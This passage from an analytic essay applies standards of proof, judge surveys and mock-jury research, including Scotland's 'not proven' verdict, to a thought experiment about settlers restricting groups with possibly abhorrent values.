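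The legal historian John Langbein, however, argued that lighter punishments for suspicion helped to end judicial torture, because judges who could punish without a confession no longer needed to extract one. He used the German term *Verdachtsstrafe*, or "punishment for suspicion", for cases in which a court believed that someone was guilty but lacked the formal proof. Judges therefore thought many of these defendants were fully guilty, but the rule about witnesses was too rigid, so they looked for a way around it.

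This suggests that an unreachable standard for exclusion might also make the milder treatments harsher. If the settlers were sure that a group was dangerous but could never meet the standard for excluding it, they might make supervision as harsh as exclusion. It would be better to set a standard for exclusion that strong evidence can meet.

Middle verdicts with consequences have survived into modern times. *Conditional Acquittal* mentions Israel as a current example and Italy as a former one. Leverick explains that an Israeli acquittal "on the basis of doubt" can have adverse consequences that an ordinary acquittal can't, whereas Scotland's "not proven" verdict had the same legal effects as "not guilty".

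### Proof of values

In *Kansas v. Carr* (2016), the US Supreme Court doubted whether a standard of proof could apply to some value judgements. To sentence the brothers Reginald and Jonathan Carr to death for several murders in Wichita, the jury had to find aggravating circumstances beyond reasonable doubt and decide that reasons for mercy did not outweigh them. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the death sentences, partly because the judge had not told jurors that reasons for mercy need not be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

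The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that aggravating circumstances are matters of fact, which a jury can find beyond reasonable doubt. But jurors may disagree about what counts as a reason for mercy, and he thought it would mean nothing to tell them that a defendant must probably deserve mercy.

If he was right, saying that the order's values are probably abhorrent might mean equally little, because that is partly a value judgement, like the jury's decision about mercy.

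Jurors, though, can grant or withhold mercy without anyone being able to show that they were mistaken. If there are moral truths, a person can be mistaken about whether endless torture is wrong. People are also more confident about some moral claims than others, and most are surer that torture is wrong than that eating meat is. The settlers could treat this confidence as a probability. They know what the deep ecologists want, so if they are 60 per cent confident that deliberately preserving so much wild suffering is abhorrent, the ecologists should get a supervised half share.

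Even someone who accepts moral probabilities should hesitate here. Supervising the ecologists would prevent some harm, but even a century of inspections would produce no evidence that bears on the question, because nobody disputes the facts. Only moral argument could change the estimate, and it may never do so.

It is also unclear whose confidence counts. Suppose a tribunal has ten members, of whom six are certain that the ecologists' aim is abhorrent and four are certain that it isn't. Their average confidence is 0.6, though no member has any doubt. If the tribunal halves the ecologists' share on that basis, its standard of proof is in effect a majority vote. It could avoid this by requiring every member to reach the threshold, but then a minority could block any restriction based on a disputed value. That may be about right for a society that doubts its own moral judgement, although it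 would also let one eccentric member block the restriction of torturers.

Buchak considers a related problem in a note, where people know what someone did but not how bad it was. She suggests that they might blame him in proportion to the expected severity of the wrong, but would still need to believe that he did it. The settlers could divide the work in a similar way. An assembly could list the abhorrent aims and decide how severe a restriction each one can justify, and a tribunal could decide the facts.

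The Carr brothers' case shows that this division doesn't have to be strict. One of the aggravating circumstances was that they had killed in an "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel manner". A jury had to find this beyond reasonable doubt, even though it isn't purely a question of fact. Jurors can do so because they largely agree about what cruelty is, though they may disagree about mercy.

The objection therefore succeeds against a tribunal that decides whether a value system is abhorrent in general, but it is much weaker against one that decides whether a group wants to inflict endless pain on unwilling people. The deep ecologists wouldn't fit that narrow description, so the settlers would have to leave them alone or persuade the assembly to extend its list.

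### Small restrictions that add up

A tribunal that has halved the order's share might meet again a year later. The probability of abhorrence is still 0.6, and the threshold for a half share is still 0.5, so the tribunal halves the remaining share. After five halvings, the order has about 3 per cent of its original share, and nobody has had to meet the 0.9 standard for exclusion.

The mistake is to use the same threshold five times. The 0.5 threshold was for taking the first half of the order's worlds, which a harmless group can most easily spare. The following table uses the earlier square-root model.

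| Halving | Share left | Threshold for this halving alone | Threshold for the whole reduction from a full share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Second | 25% | 0.624 | 0.571 |
| Third | 12.5% | 0.701 | 0.596 |
| Fourth | 6.25% | 0.768 | 0.615 |
| Fifth | 3.1% | 0.824 | 0.630 |

A natural remedy is to judge each reduction by its cumulative effect, comparing what the group would have left with its original full share. Under this rule, shown in the last column, the tribunal would stop after three halvings. That is an improvement, but it still leaves the order with only an eighth of its share. In this model, the best of these shares at 0.6 is a half. An eighth still passes because the cumulative test compares it only with a full share, and it is very slightly better than that.

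The tribunal should instead calculate a new threshold for each step, as in the third column. This would allow the first halving at 0.6 but refuse the second. The superiority condition rests on the same principle, that a restriction has to improve on the next milder one and not merely on doing nothing.

The cumulative test is still useful for detecting reductions that amount to exclusion. Suppose a community can't survive on less than a tenth of its normal share. The fourth halving would leave it with 6.25 per cent, so the settlers should treat this step as total exclusion and require a probability of at least 0.9. Under the square-root model alone, 0.768 would be enough, because in that model a tiny share still has some value. The safest rule is to require the higher of two standards, the one for the step itself and the one for the condition in which it leaves the group.

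Repeated hearings can also harm an acceptable group, even if each tribunal uses the right threshold. Suppose every annual hearing has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly reducing the group's share, the errors are independent, and nobody ever reverses a reduction. The chance of at least one wrongful reduction within five years is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The repeated hedging that worries Ross could ruin a harmless minority in this way. The settlers could guard against this by reopening a case only when there is new evidence, and by making shares as easy to restore as to reduce.

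### When groups disagree about which restriction is worse

The four treatments run from mildest to harshest, and supervision counts as milder than the loss of any worlds. A total utilitarian movement might agree with that ranking, because inspectors would hardly bother it, but it would lose nearly half of what it values if it lost half its resources. The religious order, whose central rite is invalid if an outsider watches, might rather give up half its worlds than let anyone inspect them.

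Suppose the settlers can grant a group either a full share with supervision or half a share without it. Either restriction would reduce the loss an abhorrent group causes from 100 to 60.

| Restriction | Loss to the order if acceptable | Threshold for the order | Loss to the utilitarians if acceptable | Threshold for the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised full share | 200 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.20 |
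| Unsupervised half share | 30 | 0.43 | 150 | 0.79 |

Each threshold is set by comparing a restriction with an unrestricted full share. If the settlers used the utilitarians' threshold for everyone, they would send inspectors to the order at a probability of 0.3, when they should leave it alone. If they used the order's threshold for a half share, they would take half the utilitarians' worlds at a probability of 0.5, when inspectors would prevent just as much harm and do far less damage if the movement were acceptable.

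The ends of the scale are less open to dispute. A group with an unrestricted full share can always invite inspectors or give worlds away, so no restriction can make it better off. A group offered a supervised share can turn it down, so exclusion can't be better for it than the offer. The disagreement is about the middle, where a single scale forces the settlers to rank one restriction below the other for every group.

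The settlers could let each group choose between the two restrictions. Harmless groups would then avoid the one they dread most, but abhorrent groups would choose whichever hampered them least. If the order wanted to torture a few prominent apostates, it would give up half its worlds to keep inspectors away from the rest. The settlers should offer a group a choice only between restrictions that would be about equally effective against it, so some groups may get no choice.

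A group's choice can also be incriminating. Suppose that 80 per cent of abhorrent groups would rather lose worlds than admit inspectors, compared with 30 per cent of acceptable ones. If a group with a 0.4 probability of being abhorrent refuses the inspectors, that probability rises to 0.64. The inference is sound, but it means that a harmless order that wants privacy both loses worlds and comes under more suspicion. The settlers could promise not to use the choice as evidence. They would lose some accuracy, though less than it seems, because abhorrent groups would soon learn to accept inspectors if refusal counted against them.

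So a fixed ladder can order the treatments wrongly for some groups, but graded standards don't require one. The settlers can calculate the thresholds separately for each kind of group, though this makes the system more complicated and harder for groups to predict. They will also have to take some claims about harm on trust, since any group facing inspection has a reason to claim that its rites are secret.

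### Several strong parts and a weaker whole

The claim that the order is abhorrent has three parts and is less probable than any one of them, which matters most for exclusion. Suppose each part has a probability of 0.9. A tribunal that checked the parts one at a time would find that each met the standard for exclusion. But if the parts are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which justifies only a supervised half share.

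A claim can fall short of a standard of proof even when each of its parts meets that standard. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and it gets worse as the number of parts grows. If a claim had ten independent parts, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole claim would have a probability of about 0.35, so a tribunal could exclude a group that was probably acceptable. An assembly could easily overlook this when adding conditions to its definition of abhorrence to protect minorities. Each new condition would make exclusion harder, but the tribunal could find every condition proved while becoming less certain that all of them were true.

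For the whole claim to reach 0.9, three equally probable and independent parts would each need a probability of about 0.965.

However, the settlers can't always multiply the probabilities of the parts. If three parts each have a 0.1 probability of being false, the chance that at least one is false is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the probability of the whole claim is between 0.7 and 0.9. It would be close to 0.9 if the evidence for all three parts came from the same two former members, who were either honest about everything or lying about everything. A tribunal has to ask how the parts are connected before it can say how probable the whole claim is.

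Judging the whole claim can also help those who want a restriction. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the order would torture apostates and an independent 0.5 probability that it would torture prisoners of war. Neither probability is close to 0.9, but the probability that at least one accusation is true is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A tribunal that considered each accusation separately would underestimate the danger, which is the opposite of the error it would make by considering each part of a claim separately.

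Standards based on belief handle this less easily. If the settlers believe each of the three parts, it seems that they should also believe the whole claim, although its probability may be only 0.73. Buchak calls this the conjunction principle and explains how it leads to a contradiction in a large lottery. Each ticket is very likely to lose, so someone who believes whatever is probable enough will believe that each one will lose. By the conjunction principle, they should then believe that every ticket will lose, but they also believe that one will win. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by denying that people must believe the combination of everything they believe. The problem is a good reason for the settlers to require that any belief used to justify exclusion also meet the 0.9 threshold as a whole.

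A version of the lottery also arises among the groups they clear. Suppose they know that exactly one of 100 communities is abhorrent but have no idea which. Each has a 0.99 probability of being acceptable, so they should grant each one a full share without supervision, even though they are certain that one of these decisions is wrong. On the original figures, clearing all 100 produces a total loss of 100, all from the abhorrent community. Supervising all of them would reduce that community's loss to 60 but add a loss of 10 for each of the other 99, for a total of 1,050.

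## Do the people who apply graded standards keep them apart?

A graded scheme depends on people applying each standard as written. If tribunal members used the same rough sense of "proved" for every restriction, the religious order, at 0.6, might lose half its worlds, all of them or none, depending on who heard its case. Researchers have been asking judges and jurors what the standards mean for more than fifty years, and have also run experiments in which mock jurors decide invented cases.

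### How far judges agree

On average, judges keep the three main standards well apart, at about 55, 75 and 90 per cent in McCauliff's survey, but they disagree about the middle one. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Schwartz and Seaman, 2013) reports that 111 of the 170 judges McCauliff surveyed put clear and convincing evidence at 70 to 80 per cent, while 31 put it at 65 or lower and 28 at 85 or higher. If a restriction required clear and convincing evidence, 31 of the judges would impose it on a group when the case against the group was 67 per cent likely to be true, and 28 would refuse to impose it even at 82 per cent.

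Small changes in wording also changed the judges' figures. "Preponderance of the evidence" means "more probable than not", yet the judges averaged 55.3 per cent for the first phrase and 52.6 for the second. They put "probable cause" about four points above "reasonable cause", although the U.S. Supreme Court treats the two as equivalent.

Adding more standards makes them harder to keep apart. In 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein published a survey of ten New York judges that included a fourth standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", meant to be stricter than clear and convincing evidence but weaker than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Two of the judges gave the same percentage for both middle standards. Another put the fourth standard at 90 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 85, which reverses their intended order. McCauliff concluded that courts didn't need the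 fourth standard.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports how 124 judges rated six standards. Their average ratings for three of these were within six points of one another: 49.7 per cent for probable cause, which police need for an arrest, 54.4 for a preponderance, and 55.3 for "substantial probability", which can justify holding a suspect before trial. The law treats these three as different, but the judges' ratings of the six standards fell into only about four levels.

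The judges differed most about the lowest standard, reasonable suspicion, which lets police stop someone briefly. The standard deviation, the typical spread of answers around their average, was 22.5 points for reasonable suspicion and only 7 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge one standard deviation below the average would accept a suspicion as reasonable at about 20 per cent, while a judge one standard deviation above it would require about 65. One of McCauliff's judges left this question blank because he had "never heard of this one". The settlers want to begin supervision at 0.2, so the standard they would use most often is probably the one that words describe least reliably.

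Judges gave all of these figures when they saw the standards side by side and had to pick a number. A judge who says a standard requires a probability of 75 per cent may treat it as met at 60 per cent when deciding a case.

### What mock jurors do with the standards

Kagehiro and Stanton tested decisions directly in 1985. They gave undergraduates a summary of a civil trial and one of the three standards, either in ordinary legal language or as a percentage (51, 71 or 91). Their first experiment had 198 participants, after they excluded 54 for mistakes on questions checking the set-up, and their second had 220. The students found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose when it was given as a percentage, but the choice of standard made no statistically significant difference when it was given in legal language.

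With a couple of hundred students divided among several sets of instructions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the legal wording. But *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a later review of such experiments, reached a similar conclusion. Definitions with percentages had the intended effect, with or without legal language, and definitions in words alone did not.

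Numbers helped less in other studies. In *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, Woody and Greene (2012) asked mock jurors to read about two personal injury trials and decide whether the defendant should pay extra damages as a punishment. The jurors were as likely to find against the defendant under the criminal standard as under a preponderance of the evidence, and it hardly mattered whether the instruction used words or numbers. Woody and Greene suspect that people put less effort into their thinking when the material is complicated. In a master's thesis, Lariviere (2015) found that mock jurors set aside the Canadian civil standard even when both the standard and the evidence were precise.

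Schwartz and Seaman ran the experiment most relevant to a scheme with neighbouring tiers. American law presumes that a patent is valid, and a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn it. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court added that if jurors have heard evidence the patent office never considered, the judge may remind them of that. Schwartz and Seaman gave a broad sample of jury-eligible people the same dispute with one of three instructions: a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, or clear and convincing evidence plus the reminder.

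Participants rejected the patent more often under a preponderance than under plain clear and convincing evidence, so they did tell the two adjacent standards apart. Schwartz and Seaman expected the reminder to produce a result in between, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those under a preponderance. If the settlers tell a tribunal that earlier inspectors never saw the leaders' letters, they could unintentionally lower the standard in the same way, though the letters may deserve extra weight.

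Jurors often set the civil standard too high. In a 1971 survey by Simon and Mahan, the median judge put a preponderance at 54 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 88. The median juror put them at 75 and 86, which leaves only 11 points for any standard in between. Saxton later questioned Wyoming jurors after trials. Of 68 civil jurors, 38 per cent were fairly or very sure that the plaintiff had to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Both samples were small, but Berg also found a civil threshold of 80 per cent in *Quantification of standards of proof thresholds in criminal and civil litigation*. A tribunal that made this mistake would leave the order with all its worlds, even though a probability of 0.6 is enough to halve its share.

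Jurors may need to see the other standards to understand their own. In one American civil case, the jury returned to ask whether it should apply "beyond the shadow of a doubt". McCauliff thinks such jurors want to hear where their case belongs in the full range of standards. The settlers could easily show every tribunal the full list of treatments and thresholds.

### Do harsher penalties already raise the standard?

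If people demand more proof before imposing a severe penalty without being told to, a graded scheme would partly formalize what they already do. In a 1978 experiment by Kerr, mock jurors convicted less often when they expected a conviction to bring a more severe penalty. This fits Ross's view that higher stakes call for stronger evidence.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) looked for the same effect in real trials, using more than 200,000 historic cases from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, so the researchers could compare verdicts for crimes that had just lost it with verdicts for crimes that hadn't. They also studied the interruption of transportation, the shipping of convicts overseas, during the American Revolution. Juries generally became harsher when the expected punishment became milder, especially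 after the end of the death penalty.

However, the jurors may not have changed their standard of proof. They may have been sure of a thief's guilt and refused to let him hang. English juries sometimes convicted a thief but valued the stolen goods just below the amount that carried the death penalty, which Blackstone called "pious perjury". These jurors accepted that the defendant was a thief and undervalued the goods in protest against the law.

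The two explanations make different predictions. A higher standard should mainly help defendants whose guilt is doubtful, whereas a protest should also help those who are plainly guilty. Trial records don't show how sure the jurors were, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from records alone. Researchers could distinguish them more easily in an experiment that asks each juror for a probability of guilt as well as a verdict.

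The seriousness of the crime differs from the severity of the penalty, and research on its effect conflicts. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe a study by De Keijser and others that asked about shoplifting, burglary and rape. People tolerated fewer wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction as the crime became more serious, which implies a lower standard. But Lundrigan and colleagues also cite several studies in which serious charges made acquittal more likely.

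The threshold formula allows for both results, because a serious charge usually implies a harsher penalty, which raises the threshold, and a more dangerous offender, which lowers it. An experiment that changes only the charge can't show which one influenced the jurors.

The settlers risk counting the same harm twice. Their threshold of 0.9 for exclusion already accounts for the loss a harmless group would suffer. If they put that threshold into words, and tribunal members read the words more strictly because exclusion is so terrible, the tribunal will in effect apply a higher threshold than the settlers chose.

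### The attraction of the middle

People may also choose a middle option just because it is in the middle. Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky tested this compromise effect with legal decisions in 1996. Participants read about a killing and chose from a list of possible offences. They were more likely to choose an offence over its neighbour when it was the middle option than when it was at one end.

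Suppose a lower tribunal can grant a group a full share, a supervised full share or a supervised half share, while a higher one can grant a supervised full share, grant a supervised half share or exclude the group. The group has a 0.4 probability of being abhorrent. On the settlers' original figures, the expected loss is 30 with a supervised full share and 36 with a supervised half share, so both tribunals should grant the supervised full share. That is the lower tribunal's middle option, but the higher one's is the supervised half share. If the higher tribunal tends to choose its middle option, it will take half the group's worlds on the same evidence.

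Leverick worries that jurors would use Picinali's conditional acquittal as a "cop-out" to avoid a harder decision. Picinali replies that choosing it could be perfectly rational, because a new verdict changes when conviction and full acquittal are justified. His reply is correct but incomplete. A useful middle option should take some cases from each side, but adding or removing an extreme option shouldn't change which of two other options is better. Under the compromise effect, it changes which of the two people prefer. Leverick suggests that conditional acquittal might work best with professional judges, though legal training may not remove the attraction of a compromise.

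### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish juries long had three verdicts: guilty, not guilty and not proven. Whiteley (2024), in *The Three-Verdict Problem*, traces "not proven" to the seventeenth century, when judges began deciding guilt themselves and asking juries only whether particular facts were proven. The verdict remained after that system ended, but appeal courts discouraged judges from explaining what it meant.

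Lawyers didn't agree on the meaning of "not proven" either. In the nineteenth century, A. V. Dicey thought that "not guilty" declared the accused innocent, which left "not proven" for every case where the jury was unconvinced either way. William Forsyth thought that "not guilty" covered any ordinary failure of proof, so "not proven" implied that the jury had come close to convicting. A defendant who was 40 per cent likely to be guilty would probably be "not proven" for Dicey and "not guilty" for Forsyth. Whiteley favours a version of Dicey's view that depends on what the jurors believe.

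In research for the Scottish Government published in 2019, Ormston and colleagues put 969 people on 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a film of a rape or assault trial that was designed to be finely balanced, and then deliberated. Individual jurors were less likely to favour conviction when "not proven" was available. "Not proven" is just another name for an acquittal, so offering it shouldn't affect whether the prosecution has proved its case. The result suggests that a middle label can make people less likely to choose the harshest option, even if the label has no separate legal effect.

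The comparison with a half share is limited for the same reason. "Not proven" had the same formal consequences as "not guilty", so a juror who chose it imposed no penalty. Taking half of an acceptable group's worlds harms the group, so a tribunal might be more careful. Scottish jurors also had no threshold to apply. Their confusion is good evidence against an undefined middle verdict, but weaker evidence against a clearly defined one.

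In April 2023 the Scottish Government introduced a bill to abolish the verdict, and the Scottish Parliament passed it in September 2025. Supporters of abolition argued that nobody could say what the verdict meant, that it left a stigma on acquitted people, and that it gave victims no clear answer. The same legislation requires two thirds of jurors to agree on a conviction, where a simple majority used to be enough.

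### Can words carry the thresholds?

Roberts doesn't think anyone could find usable wording for a middle verdict that would reliably match a theory of what each outcome is worth. He thinks telling jurors to convict if they are sure and otherwise acquit is barely credible, and that further options would mostly confuse them. Picinali answers with his comparison to everyday grading, and adds that translating probabilities into verbal formulas has precedent.

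An experiment at the London School of Economics in the early 1970s supports Roberts. Mock juries heard a recording of a rape trial and received one of three instructions. They convicted most often under the civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence, slightly less often when told to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and much less often when told to feel "sure and certain". The conviction rate therefore differed more between the two wordings of the criminal standard than between the reasonable-doubt wording and the civil standard.

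Picinali's comparison is still useful, because universities don't rely on the words "good" and "excellent" alone when they mark essays. They also give examiners sample answers and have a second person check the marks. The settlers could likewise give tribunal members practice cases, compare their estimates and discuss the differences. This might bring the members' readings of a standard closer together, but it wouldn't show that the shared reading was right.

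Roberts also doubts that experiments could settle how a middle verdict would affect juries, since psychologists usually study individual jurors, whereas real juries deliberate. A tribunal on value systems would also differ from most mock juries in that its members could be trained, hear many cases and give written reasons. The habit of applying the criminal standard to everything would probably be fairly easy to correct. Disagreement about low standards seems more likely to persist, because experienced judges disagree about them too. The compromise effect might also persist, especially if members had to reach an agreement.

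Tribunal members would also have a stronger motive than jurors to bend the rules. Jurors rarely gain from a verdict, but tribunal members might belong to groups that want the order's worlds. In *Adjusting Legal Standards*, Lavie, Ganor and Feldman reason that if people shift their view of the evidence towards the result they want, they may also shift their reading of the standard.

Numerical thresholds would make the second kind of shift harder. One panel could estimate the probability, and the settlers' table would then determine the treatment. But a member who wanted to halve a group's share could still raise an estimate from 0.48 to 0.51. The settlers could look for this by checking whether estimates cluster just above the thresholds. They could also compare members' forecasts with what inspectors later found, though this would only work for forecasts about events like next year's inspections,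 not for forecasts about what the order's descendants would do in a million years.
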